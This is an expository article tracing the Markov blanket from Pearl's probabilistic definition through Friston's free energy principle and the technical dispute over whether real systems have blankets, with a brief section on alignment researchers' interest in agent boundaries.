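# The Markov blanket from active inference to AI alignment work on agent boundaries

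## What a Markov blanket is in a probabilistic model

A Markov blanket is a set of variables in a probabilistic model that separates other variables from one another. Once the values in the blanket are known, the variables on one side give no further information about those on the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, mainly as an aid to calculation. About twenty-five years later, the neuroscientist Karl Friston used it to describe the separation between a living system and its surroundings. From about 2021, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, used it to define objects, agents, and the parts of a person that an AI should leave alone. It is unclear whether researchers in the two fields mean the same thing by the term, or whether either group has learned from the other.

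### Causal graphs and conditional independence

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of values that its variables can take. Written out in full, such a model soon becomes unmanageable: as Pearl (1986) noted in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, a table for n yes-or-no propositions needs 2ⁿ entries, which for thirty propositions is already more than a billion. His remedy was to draw each proposition as a node and to run an arrow into it from every node that influences it directly. These are its parents, and it is their child. One then stores only the probability of each node given its parents, and multiplies the small tables together to recover the whole:

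p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

No path of arrows may lead from a node back to itself. When each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, the drawing is a causal graph. Pearl also allowed other readings, such as arrows that record only association, in which case their direction is mostly a computational convenience.

What makes the drawing useful is that missing arrows imply independence. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, call two sets of variables X and Y conditionally independent given a third set Z if

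p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

for every combination of values in which z has a probability above zero. In words, someone who already knows z would not revise an estimate of x on learning y. Z then screens off X from Y. The practical benefit, as Pearl and colleagues put it, is "permission to ignore": a reasoning system that knows z can leave y out of its calculation of x.

Which variables screen off which depends on how arrows meet along the paths between them. In a chain (X → Z → Y) or a fork (X ← Z → Y), X and Y are normally dependent, and knowing Z makes them independent. When two arrows point into the same node (X → Z ← Y), that node is called a collider. Here X and Y are independent, but knowing Z or anything downstream of it can make them dependent. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a node on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set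 contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. A set that blocks every path between X and Y screens them off from each other in every distribution that fits the graph.

### Pearl's definition and the general one

The Markov blanket of a node, in Pearl's sense, is a set of variables that makes the node independent of all the remaining variables in the model. In a Bayesian network, the node's parents, its children, and the children's other parents form such a set. Pearl had this method of finding one by 1986, when he called the result a "screening neighborhood". He introduced the name "Markov blanket" in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988).

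Pearl and colleagues illustrate the recipe on a five-node graph, which is easier to follow with everyday labels. The season influences whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains. The sprinkler and the rain both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler's blanket consists of the season (its parent), the wet pavement (its child) and the rain (the child's other parent). Slipperiness is outside the blanket because it adds no information about the sprinkler once we know whether the pavement is wet.

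People find it odd that the blanket includes the rain, since the rain neither affects the sprinkler nor is affected by it. The rain has to be included because the wet pavement is a collider. If one knows that the pavement is wet and then learns that it rained, the sprinkler is less likely to have been on, because the rain accounts for the water. A blanket without the rain would omit that information.

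*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, shows how a Markov blanket reduces computation in a network with eighteen hidden variables and two observed ones. The paper uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. The method adjusts the estimate for one variable at a time, using averages over the others. Without blankets, each adjustment averages over the seventeen other hidden variables. The variable chosen as an example has a blanket of six variables, so its adjustment can leave out the other eleven. The saving is far larger in models with hundreds or thousands of variables.

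A more general definition needs no graph at all. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, divide a system into three sets of variables, x, b and y, and call b a Markov blanket if

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

This is conditional independence given b. In a graph without loops, a set that satisfies Pearl's recipe also satisfies this equation. The reverse need not hold. A set can satisfy the equation because of the particular probabilities in the model, even when no arrow is missing from the graph. The alignment researcher John Wentworth later used the name "structural blanket" for the narrower kind, a fixed set of nodes that cuts a graph in two.

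The equation either holds or fails. For a measure of how badly it fails, one uses conditional mutual information. Plain mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, writes it as

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains on average after one learns X. The conditional version computes the same quantity separately for each value of b and averages the results:

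I(X; Y | B) = Σ p(x, b, y) log [ p(x, y | b) / ( p(x | b) p(y | b) ) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm equals one exactly where the blanket equation holds. The sum is therefore zero if b is a perfect blanket and positive otherwise. In any application to physical things, one would expect some leakage, and the sum measures how much there is.

### Two examples with three bits

In the chain X → B → Y, X is a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. B copies X but flips it 10% of the time, and Y copies B with the same error rate. Y differs from X when exactly one of the two copies is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y from one bit to about 0.68 bits, the entropy of an 18/82 split, so X and Y share about 0.32 bits of information.

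Now suppose we know that B = 1. X and Y are then each 1 with probability 0.9. Both are 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probabilities of the other combinations factor in the same way. Once B is known, X gives no further information about Y, so the conditional mutual information is zero and B is a Markov blanket between X and Y.

For the second case, let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let B be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Because X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. But given B = 1, X = 0 forces Y = 1 and X = 1 forces Y = 0, so their mutual information is now one bit. Mielniczuk uses the same construction as the standard example of two variables that are informative only in combination.

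B is in the middle of both drawings. In the second, X → B ← Y, it is a collider, so conditioning on it creates the dependence between X and Y that a blanket is supposed to remove. Pearl's recipe correctly gives the blanket of X as B and Y, the only other variables in the model.

The same thing can happen with a physical partition. If the position of a flexible membrane depends on the pressure on both sides, someone who knows the position can infer something about the outer pressure from the inner pressure. So listing whatever lies between a thing and its surroundings is not a reliable way to find a Markov blanket.

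### Blankets and minimal blankets

The set of all other variables in the model is always a blanket of a node, though a useless one. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, follow Pearl in reserving the term "Markov boundary" for a blanket in which every member is needed for the independence to hold. But Mielniczuk, like Bruineberg and colleagues, uses "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. A Markov boundary is also different from the "boundary" of a living system that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defined in 2022.

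Pearl's recipe does not always give the minimal set, because one distribution can have several graphs. For the chain of noisy copies, building the graph in the order X, Y, B requires an arrow from X to Y, because the two share 0.32 bits of information, and arrows from both to B. The recipe then gives B and Y as the blanket of X, even though the probabilities have not changed and B alone is still enough. Pearl and colleagues warn that a different ordering of the variables may show a smaller blanket.

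A variable may also have more than one minimal blanket. Suppose that a model contains the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that temperature is all one needs to predict some outcome. Either reading alone is then a minimal blanket of the outcome, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one. Liu and Liu prove that multiple minimal blankets arise only when two sets of variables carry interchangeable information about a third. This cannot happen if every combination of values has positive probability, but *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) describes data with several minimal blankets as common in practice. Any attempt to infer an object's boundary from its statistics therefore has to allow for several possible boundaries.

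### What the definition leaves out

Pearl and colleagues list symmetry as a property of conditional independence: if Z screens off X from Y, it also screens off Y from X. A blanket therefore doesn't determine which side is the inside. In the chain of noisy copies, either X or Y could be called the interior and the other the environment. A modeller who wants that distinction has to add it separately, as Friston did when he divided a system and its surroundings into internal, external, sensory and active states.

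Every node in every model has a Markov blanket, so having one does not make a variable special. In the sprinkler example, the rain has a blanket, and so does the season, which is not a physical object and has no location. Pearl's nodes stood for propositions, and a blanket around a proposition need not enclose a region of space or consist of any material. A modeler may be able to choose the variables so that the blanket coincides with a skin or a cell wall, but the match is then due in good part to that choice.

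The definition also leaves out time. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks that are "acyclic" and "atemporal", meaning that they have no feedback loops and do not represent time. Organisms have many feedback loops, but a graph without loops can represent them if each variable has a separate node for each moment, as Bruineberg and colleagues mention. A cell's state now can then influence its surroundings a moment later, and they can influence the cell after that. The definition applies to this larger graph, but it does not specify whether a blanket should separate the variables at a single moment or across their whole history. Nor does it require the blanket around a thing today to have any connection with the blanket around it tomorrow.

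Finally, the definition of a Markov blanket leaves out purpose. *understanding agency through markov blankets*, an essay on LessWrong, the online forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion, gives the example of a rock. A rock has reasonably clear boundaries, but few people would call it an agent. So a blanket could at most show where an agent ends, once we have some other reason to think an agent is there.

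### Why alignment researchers want to know where an agent ends

The usual theories of rational choice take as given which events are an agent's observations and which are its actions. Game theory similarly begins with a list of players and the moves open to each. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that boundaries are a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. This gap matters when giving an AI system a rule against harming people. Talking to someone changes the state of their brain, and so does drugging them. A rule that permits the first and forbids the second needs some account of what is inside a person's boundary and which ways of influencing it are acceptable. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, says in a conversation reproduced in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* that he would like a mathematical definition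 of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", and that he sees no fundamental reason why one could not exist. He doubted at the time that Markov blankets would provide it. It is easy to see why they appeal to others, since the definition is exact and applies to any probabilistic model, and conditional mutual information measures how much influence gets past the blanket.

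## How Friston made the blanket a boundary of living systems, 2013 to 2019

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1944 how physics and chemistry could account for events inside the spatial boundary of a living organism. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, suggested that much of the answer may lie in the existence of the boundary. He argued that any system that has a Markov blanket and settles into a steady pattern of behaviour will appear to maintain itself and to model its surroundings. He also argued that such blankets are almost inevitable where things interact only at short range.

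Friston had earlier argued that organisms must minimise a quantity called variational free energy, because otherwise their states would disperse without limit. This argument motivated active inference, the theory that organisms perceive and act so as to reduce free energy. By 2013 he found the argument "somewhat tautological" and reversed it, arguing that anything that exists behind a Markov blanket will look as if it minimises free energy. In this form, the free energy principle is the claim that one can describe any system that persists behind a Markov blanket as inferring the causes of its sensory states.

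### From short-range forces to four kinds of state

Friston considers many small systems, each with its own position, that affect only their near neighbours. Two that are far apart can influence each other only through the systems between them, and Friston concludes that those in between form a Markov blanket. His main example is a cell, whose membrane separates the states inside from those outside because electrochemical forces have a short range. Friston infers conditional independence from the absence of direct influence. This inference is valid in Pearl's loop-free graphs, but Friston's systems are full of feedback, and critics have contested this step since 2020.

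Friston then divides the blanket in two. Sensory states are the part of the blanket that external states influence directly, and active states are the rest. Together with the internal and external states, this makes four kinds:

| Kind of state | States that directly influence it | In a cell | In an animal with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | external, sensory, active | the surroundings | the surroundings |
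| Sensory | external, sensory, active | the cell surface | sense organs |
| Active | sensory, active, internal | filaments of the cell's skeleton | muscles and other effectors |
| Internal | sensory, active, internal | the cell's interior | the brain |

External and internal states affect each other only through the blanket. Friston likens the resulting loop to the cycle of perception and action. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states separates inward influence from outward influence, which Pearl's definition doesn't do. But the division still doesn't determine which side is the organism, because the pattern of influences stays the same if one swaps "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active" throughout the table.

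### Why the flow climbs the density

Friston describes the whole system by an equation of the form

rate of change of x = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the states together, f(x) is the flow (the average direction and speed of change at each point), and ω stands for random fluctuations. He assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that over a long enough period the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. One can then treat that share as the probability p(x) of finding the system in that state at a random moment. Standard results from the physics of random systems give, in a simplified form,

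f(x) = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p(x)

The gradient ∇ ln p(x) points in the direction in which the logarithm of the probability rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the random fluctuations, and the term with Γ moves the system towards the states it occupies most often, which exactly offsets the spreading caused by the fluctuations. The term with Q makes the system circulate among states of equal probability. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

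The formula is simpler with a single variable because there is no circulation. If an animal's temperature varies around 37 °C in a bell curve with variance σ², then f(x) = −Γ(x − 37)/σ², a pull back towards 37 that grows with distance. A marble in a shaken bowl of syrup behaves in much the same way. Any system of this kind with a steady distribution "climbs the density", whether or not it is alive, because otherwise the distribution would not stay steady.

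Because of the blanket, the flow of internal and active states does not depend directly on external states. Friston infers that this flow must equal its own average over the external states, and that it moves the system toward its more probable states. The probability of the system's states still reflects which external states tend to accompany them. Friston therefore says that internal and active states behave as if they knew where they were in the space of external states, even though the blanket hides those external states from them.

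### Free energy and the reading of internal states as beliefs

Each state of the blanket corresponds to a probability distribution over external states and to a most likely internal state. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, restate the argument by pairing the two, so that the internal state stands for the distribution. They call this distribution, q(η), a belief about the external state η, in a technical sense that doesn't require opinions and so can apply to a bacterium.

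Free energy measures how well the belief fits. In a version that Friston uses in later work, with s for sensory and a for active states,

F = E[−ln p(η, s, a)] − H[q]

F = −ln p(s, a) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s, a)]

F = E[−ln p(s, a | η)] + D[q(η) ‖ p(η)]

where E is an average taken over q. All three lines give the same number.

The average in the top line, called the energy, is low if the external states that are probable under the belief q often occur together with the current blanket states. For a given energy, a more spread-out belief has higher entropy H[q] and so lower free energy.

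In the middle line, −ln p(s, a) is the surprisal, which is large when the blanket is in a state it rarely occupies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the belief differs from the true distribution of external states given the blanket. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

The bottom line splits the same quantity into inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy is how improbable the blanket states would be if the external states were as believed. Complexity is how much the belief differs from the long-run distribution of external states.

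Suppose that food is either near a cell or not. The cell's blanket is in its present state 10% of the time, and when it is, food is near with probability 0.8. The surprisal of this state is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the internal state encodes a probability of 0.8, the divergence is zero and free energy is 2.30. If it encodes 0.5, the divergence is about 0.22 and free energy rises to about 2.53.

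In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) separate perception from action by writing free energy as surprisal plus a divergence. Changing internal states can reduce only the divergence, which they interpret as perception. Active states can change the surprisal, which they interpret as action. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal. The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, so a system that keeps its free energy low stays within a limited range of states, as an organism does when it holds its temperature steady.

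It is less clear how much the talk of belief adds. The 2013 version of free energy also includes the internal states in the surprisal. Its proof concludes that the belief must equal the true distribution, in which case the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) defines the two distributions as equal and grants that a reader could see a "sleight of hand" in this. The equations of motion are the same whether or not one mentions beliefs. Friston and colleagues therefore say that one can describe simple systems *as if* they held beliefs, and compare this to saying that a lectern believes the best way to persist is to do nothing.

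### The primordial soup

To show that such systems arise without design, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems moving in two dimensions. Each had a position, a velocity and three electrochemical variables. The electrochemical variables followed the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. Subsystems less than one unit apart influenced one another's electrochemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other more weakly if their electrochemical states were similar. A pull towards the centre held the soup together. Friston also made a random third of the subsystems "functionally closed", so they could not affect the electrochemistry of others.

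Some settings turned the soup into something like a gas and others into something like a crystal, and in some cases violent collisions kept it from settling. For most settings it settled after about 1,000 simulated seconds. Friston analysed a run of 2,048 seconds.

He recorded which subsystems had influenced which during the last 256 seconds in a matrix A, and from it computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

For any chosen set of subsystems, the three terms in B identify its children, its parents and its children's other parents, so B expresses Pearl's definition of a Markov blanket as a matrix. Friston used the principal eigenvector of B to score each subsystem by how densely connected it was, and treated the eight with the highest scores as internal. He then used B to find their blanket.

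This procedure would return a blanket for any eight subsystems, and Friston chose the number eight, so finding one is not a discovery. The layout is more interesting, with the internal subsystems close together, active ones around them and sensory ones further out, rather like a cell with a skeleton beneath its membrane. Some of this follows from the set-up, because only neighbours interact, and Friston calls the closeness unsurprising. The closed subsystems ended up at the edge of the soup, and no internal subsystem was closed in any run.

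Friston then tested whether the internal states carried information about events outside. He summarised the electrochemical activity of the internal subsystems over the last 512 seconds and looked for the combination that best predicted the motion of each of the 82 external subsystems. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external motion reversed in time, which destroys any real link but keeps the general character of the fluctuations. Five of the 82 external subsystems scored higher than all the reversed cases. The best-predicted subsystem was also the furthest from the interior.

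Friston gives the probability of five such results by chance as 0.00052. A binomial calculation gives that figure for six or more, and about 0.003 for five or more. Both figures assume the external subsystems are independent, but many push on one another, so the evidence is probably weaker than either figure would indicate. A connected system would be expected to show some dependence across the blanket anyway. Friston leaves open whether the internal states predicted the outside events or helped to cause them.

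In the final runs, he damaged the structure by making its active, sensory or internal subsystems functionally closed, while leaving the physical forces between them intact. The undamaged structure held its shape for another 512 seconds. When he closed the active subsystems, they moved out of the interior, and sensory subsystems moved in and disrupted it. When he closed the sensory subsystems, they drifted into the surroundings. Closing the internal subsystems had the worst effect, and they quickly moved out through their own blanket.

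Friston takes this as evidence of autopoiesis, a living thing's capacity to produce and maintain itself. But closed subsystems had already migrated to the edge in the undamaged soup, so closing any subsystems may cause the dispersal. Friston does not report closing an equal number of external subsystems, which would have been a useful comparison.

### Flames, stones and the lowest entropy

In the 2013 paper, Friston excludes some systems by requiring the pattern of influences that defines a blanket to change slowly compared with the states themselves. He says a candle flame cannot have a blanket, because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Organisms also replace their molecules, but more slowly, so the exclusion seems to be a matter of degree. By 2019 he wrote of "the blanket states of a candle flame" and treated their changing membership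 as an open mathematical problem. He set the problem aside by assuming that blanket states are well defined over a suitable time scale. Work on moving blankets from 2023 took up flames again.

Friston also acknowledges that a system has many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells and then nuclei, and by his argument each one brings active inference with it. To avoid finding life everywhere, he conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning the blankets' states vary least. He immediately gives a counterexample, a petrified stone, which has low entropy but does nothing. He suggests that living systems move widely among their possible states but keep returning to a limited number of them. He gives no threshold for separating living systems from nonliving ones.

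Organisms are also not strictly ergodic, since they grow and die. Friston grants that real systems are ergodic only locally, over roughly a lifetime.

### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff and colleagues made the existence of many blankets part of the theory. In their account, the blanket and interior of a large system consist of smaller systems, each with its own blanket and interior, from the parts of cells up to organisms and their environments. The slow behaviour of the whole constrains the fast behaviour of the parts. They acknowledge that they have not shown this nesting emerges by itself, and refer to separate simulations for that.

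Kirchhoff and colleagues were also concerned that the theory covered too much. Two pendulum clocks that hang from a movable beam will fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens observed in the seventeenth century. The beam is a Markov blanket between them, and each clock's state carries information about the other's. The 2013 argument implies that the clocks perform active inference. Kirchhoff and colleagues accepted this but called it "mere" active inference. The "adaptive" kind requires a model of the future that lets a system compare the likely results of different actions. An animal that cannot swim keeps away from a riverbank without first falling in, and a pendulum has no comparable ability. They therefore considered a blanket necessary for autonomy but far from sufficient.

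Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the blanket need not coincide with the body. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs. They count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not keep its free energy low without them. This test differs from conditional independence, and it is loose, because it would also count the insect's food as part of the blanket. Their other example is a caterpillar, most of whose body breaks down into undifferentiated cells before it becomes a butterfly. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, they identify the agent with the whole life cycle, which passes through a series of different blankets.

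### A theory of every "thing"

Friston's 2019 monograph no longer restricts the blanket to living systems. He describes it as a theory of every "thing", and defines a thing as whatever has internal states that a Markov blanket separates from the rest of the world. This raises the question of what the states belong to. Friston answers with a regress in which the states of a thing are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, whose states come from still smaller ones, with no bottom level that needs a separate definition.

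In this construction, the modeller groups states into "particles", each with a blanket and possibly an interior, then discards the interiors and keeps only the slowly changing combinations of blanket states. These become the states of the next level up, where the modeller can repeat the process. Friston applied this to the soup, grouping its 896 variables into 128 particles, then regrouping those into 18 and finally into two. Only five of the 18 had any internal states, and only one of the last two did. He chose the number of internal states per particle at each level, and he says this is one of many possible ways to divide a system.

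He derives versions of quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from the same starting point. In the classical case, a planet's position is its active state and its momentum is its sensory state. Other bodies change the planet's position only by changing its momentum. "Sensory" and "active" here describe a pattern of influence and don't imply anything like a sense organ or a muscle.

A planet or a rock then has a blanket but is inert, because its internal fluctuations average out and do not affect how it moves. In the systems that Friston calls autonomous, internal states do affect behaviour. The more elaborate of these systems take a long time to return to their steady state after a disturbance, and they look as if they choose actions according to the free energy they expect to result. This is close to Kirchhoff and colleagues' adaptive active inference. So by 2019 the blanket defined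 things in general, and other parts of the theory distinguished organisms from other things.

### The five elements of Friston's meaning

A "Markov blanket" in Friston's sense combines five elements, of which only conditional independence comes from Pearl. They provide a standard for comparing later uses of the term:

1. **Conditional independence.** The blanket states screen off internal states from external ones.
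2. **The sensory/active split.** The blanket has two parts. External states do not directly influence active states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory states.
3. **A steady state of the dynamics.** The system evolves in time, and the probability of finding it in each state settles to a fixed value. The conditional independence holds in this long-run distribution.
4. **Internal states read as beliefs.** Each typical internal state corresponds to a probability distribution over external states, so one can describe the system as if it represented its surroundings.
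5. **Free energy minimisation.** Internal and active states change, on average, as if to reduce variational free energy, which allows one to describe the changes as perception and action.

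## Do real systems have such blankets? The dispute from 2020 to 2026

The other elements of what Friston means by a Markov blanket depend on conditional independence. In 2013 he inferred this independence from the lack of direct influence between a system's inside and outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021), first circulated in 2020, showed that this inference fails. It began a dispute over which systems have blankets and what having one would prove.

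### Two definitions under one name

Biehl and colleagues found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the work of Friston's group. The 2013 paper defines it by sparse coupling, the pattern of direct influences among the four kinds of state. Later papers, including the 2019 monograph, define it by conditional independence in the long-run distribution.

Neither sparse coupling nor conditional independence implies the other. Biehl and colleagues describe a system of four variables (internal, external, sensory and active) in which every influence that sparse coupling permits has the same strength and every forbidden one is zero, yet conditional independence fails. In the distribution they report, the internal and external variables have a correlation of about 0.15 given both blanket variables. They also found a system in which conditional independence holds exactly despite weak direct influences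 across the blanket, because the effects happen to cancel.

They then checked the 2013 argument, which they divide into six steps:

1. Write the flow in terms of the slope of the long-run distribution.
2. Simplify this expression for the internal and active states.
3. Assert that some belief, encoded by the internal states, allows one to rewrite the flow in terms of free energy.
4. Conclude that the divergence between this belief and the true distribution has zero slope.
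5. Conclude that the belief equals the true distribution.
6. Interpret this equality as Bayesian inference.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 do not follow, even for systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. Without them, the interpretation in step 6 has no support.

Step 5 is the easiest to examine. Free energy is surprisal plus the divergence D from step 4. If the flow follows the slopes of both surprisal and free energy, D cannot contribute to the slope. Friston concluded that D must be at its minimum, and therefore zero. But if the slope of D is zero everywhere, D is constant in the directions in which the slope is taken, but not necessarily zero.

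If a thermometer always reads ten degrees too high, D can have zero slope even though the belief is badly wrong. Suppose the true distribution of the temperature is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, and the belief is the same curve shifted up by ten degrees. D is then 10²/2 = 50 at every temperature. Biehl and colleagues construct a system of Friston's kind in which D can be as large as one likes. They add that even a true minimum of D need not be zero, since the internal states may be unable to encode the correct belief.

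### What Friston's group conceded

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, accepted some of the observations as correct but wrote that none undermined the principle. They granted that neither definition of a blanket implies the other, and replied that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. They acknowledged that early papers had not made this restriction explicit. This is a considerable change from 2013, when short-range forces were supposed to produce blankets almost inevitably. The reply makes the blanket a condition that a system has to meet.

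The reply gives a sufficient condition for meeting it, which is that the circulating part of the flow, described by the matrix Q, does not link internal and active states with external and sensory ones. Friston and colleagues suggest that a stricter version, with no circulation between any two kinds of state, may be common where forces have a short range. Biehl and colleagues had pointed out that under a similar restriction the four kinds of state form a chain, in which sensory states can affect internal states only through active states. It is questionable whether "sensory" is still the right word for them.

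Friston and colleagues argue that the size of D makes no difference, because if D is constant, the equations of motion are the same whether it is large or small. They then say that nothing guarantees a constant D. They now claim that one can always read a system at steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and they deny that the principle says such systems minimise variational free energy. The thermometer that reads ten degrees too high seems to fit this description.

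In their reply, Friston and colleagues also defend a change in what carries the belief. In 2013 it was the internal state itself, but in later work it is the average or most likely internal state, given the blanket. This quantity can be calculated from the blanket alone, so, as Biehl and colleagues note, it cannot hold any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. It is then unclear why the belief should be attributed to the interior. Friston and colleagues accept that the inference appears only on average, and compare this to averaging recordings of a brain's response over many repetitions of a stimulus.

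Their example of a system that meets both conditions is a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the bulb is sensory, the volume of the mercury is active, and the height of the column is internal. Anyone who knows the volume learns nothing more about the height from the air temperature. The example works because the height adjusts to the volume at once and so doesn't depend on the past. Most of what happens inside an animal does depend on its past, which is the main obstacle to blankets.

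### Why the present state of the blanket is not enough

The difficulty already appears with three variables. Let b be a blanket variable that influences both an external variable η and an internal variable μ:

rate of change of b = −b + noise

rate of change of η = −η + b + noise

rate of change of μ = −μ + b + noise

The three sources of noise are independent and equally strong. Neither η nor μ directly influences the other, so the coupling is sparse. In the long run, η and μ have a correlation of 1/3. Conditioning on the present value of b lowers this to 1/5, but not to zero, because both variables still depend on earlier values of b, which cannot be fully inferred from the present one. In a causal graph with a separate node for each moment, the earlier b is a fork between η and μ, and conditioning on the later b does not block it.

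Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, worked this out for linear systems with weak influences. To second order, and with one variable of each kind, the dependence left after conditioning on the blanket is proportional to

C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa

where C_ηs is the strength with which the sensory state s influences the external state η, and so on for the internal state μ and the active state a. Each term is the product of one blanket variable's effects on the two sides, as in the example above. The sum is zero only for special combinations of strengths. One exception is a one-way loop, in which the external state influences the sensory state, which influences the internal state, which influences the active state, which influences the external state again. Even there, stronger influences generally bring the dependence back.

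The further requirement that no circulation link the different kinds of state is even harder to meet. In these linear systems, it means that any two kinds of state must influence each other symmetrically. This is not true of organisms, because an animal affects its surroundings differently from how they affect it.

Aguilera and colleagues also object to falling back on averages. The average flow at a given blanket state leaves out how the system got there, so it may be a poor guide to what the system does next. In their simulations, a prediction based on the average flow drifted like a random walk, while the real quantity did not. They compare relying on the average flow to saying that a population of organisms maximises its fitness on average, which would reveal little about how any one organism behaves.

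Friston's group could reasonably object that linear systems are a narrow class and that life is not linear. In a nonlinear example, *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2021) coupled two Lorenz systems and identified a blanket between them, but it replaced the true long-run distribution with a bell-shaped approximation. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories of the same pair without that approximation and found that the conditional mutual information was clearly above zero. It was close to zero for an uncoupled pair, which they used to check for sampling error.

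The same paper examines sparsely connected networks of six on-off units, whose distribution can be calculated exactly. When the connections were symmetric, the network settled into thermodynamic equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. When they were asymmetric, the conditional mutual information tended to rise with the network's distance from equilibrium. This counts against the theory, because living things stay far from equilibrium. But both examples have only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger systems might come closer to having blankets. Conor Heins co-authored both this paper and the original Lorenz study.

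### Weak blankets and the blanket index

The first repair relies on size. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exactly when sparse coupling gives a blanket, for systems whose long-run distribution is a bell curve. If no circulation links the internal and active states with the external and sensory ones, the condition for a linear system is

Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Q_ηs is the circulation between external and sensory states. H_sμ measures how strongly sensory and internal states depend on each other given all other states. In a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, both matrices should be mostly zeros. Their product is then likely to be zero, and this becomes more likely as the system grows.

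Heins and Da Costa say this depends on whether it is fair to assume that both matrices, the circulation and H, are local. The assumption is natural for the circulation if the system has short-range forces. It is harder to justify for H, because H describes which parts of the system are statistically independent, and that is close to what the argument has to establish.

The general claim, which Friston's group calls the sparse coupling conjecture, is that large, sparsely coupled random systems have Markov blankets. Dalton Sakthivadivel proved a weakened version in 2022, showing that a "blanket index" tends to zero as the number of variables increases. The index is zero for a perfect blanket and grows as the system approaches dense coupling throughout. A system with a small index has a weak or "soft" blanket, which lets some influence through. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022),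 in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, describe the result as approximate and as applying to systems with quadratic surprisal, which means a bell-shaped long-run distribution, but they still conclude that essentially all physical systems have blankets.

Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, used the result against *The Markov Blanket Trick*, a 2021 critique by Raja, Valluri and colleagues. In Ramstead's paraphrase, their argument is that the free energy principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, that some interesting systems have none, and that the principle therefore does not apply to those systems. Ramstead accepts the logic but rejects the second premise, arguing that the conjecture "has been proven mathematically" and covers essentially all sufficiently large systems. This claim is stronger than the description in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, whose first author is also Ramstead.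 Ramstead also suggests that soft blankets may help with candle flames.

Even in its strongest form, the result would have drawbacks. Raja and colleagues also complained that one can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference. This complaint becomes more pressing if nearly everything large has a blanket. *On Bayesian Mechanics* partly accepts it, stating that the principle applies to linear random systems but tells us nothing particularly interesting about them. A limit for large systems also doesn't tell us how leaky a given cell's boundary is.

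### Path blankets

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) makes the second repair by defining the blanket on paths, meaning whole histories of the states. The history of the internal states must be independent of the history of the external states, given the history of the blanket. This condition holds exactly in the three-variable example. Once we know the full history of b, η and μ differ from what we would predict only because of their own noise, and the two sources of noise are independent.

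For whole histories, sparse coupling does give a blanket under fairly mild assumptions. If the random fluctuations in different states are independent, the probability of a complete history is a product of four factors, one for each kind of state:

p(history) = p(start) × [external × sensory] × [active × internal]

Each factor depends only on the states that directly influence that kind of state. If we fix the blanket's history, the first bracket involves only the external history, and the second only the internal history. The two histories are then independent, as long as the starting states are too.

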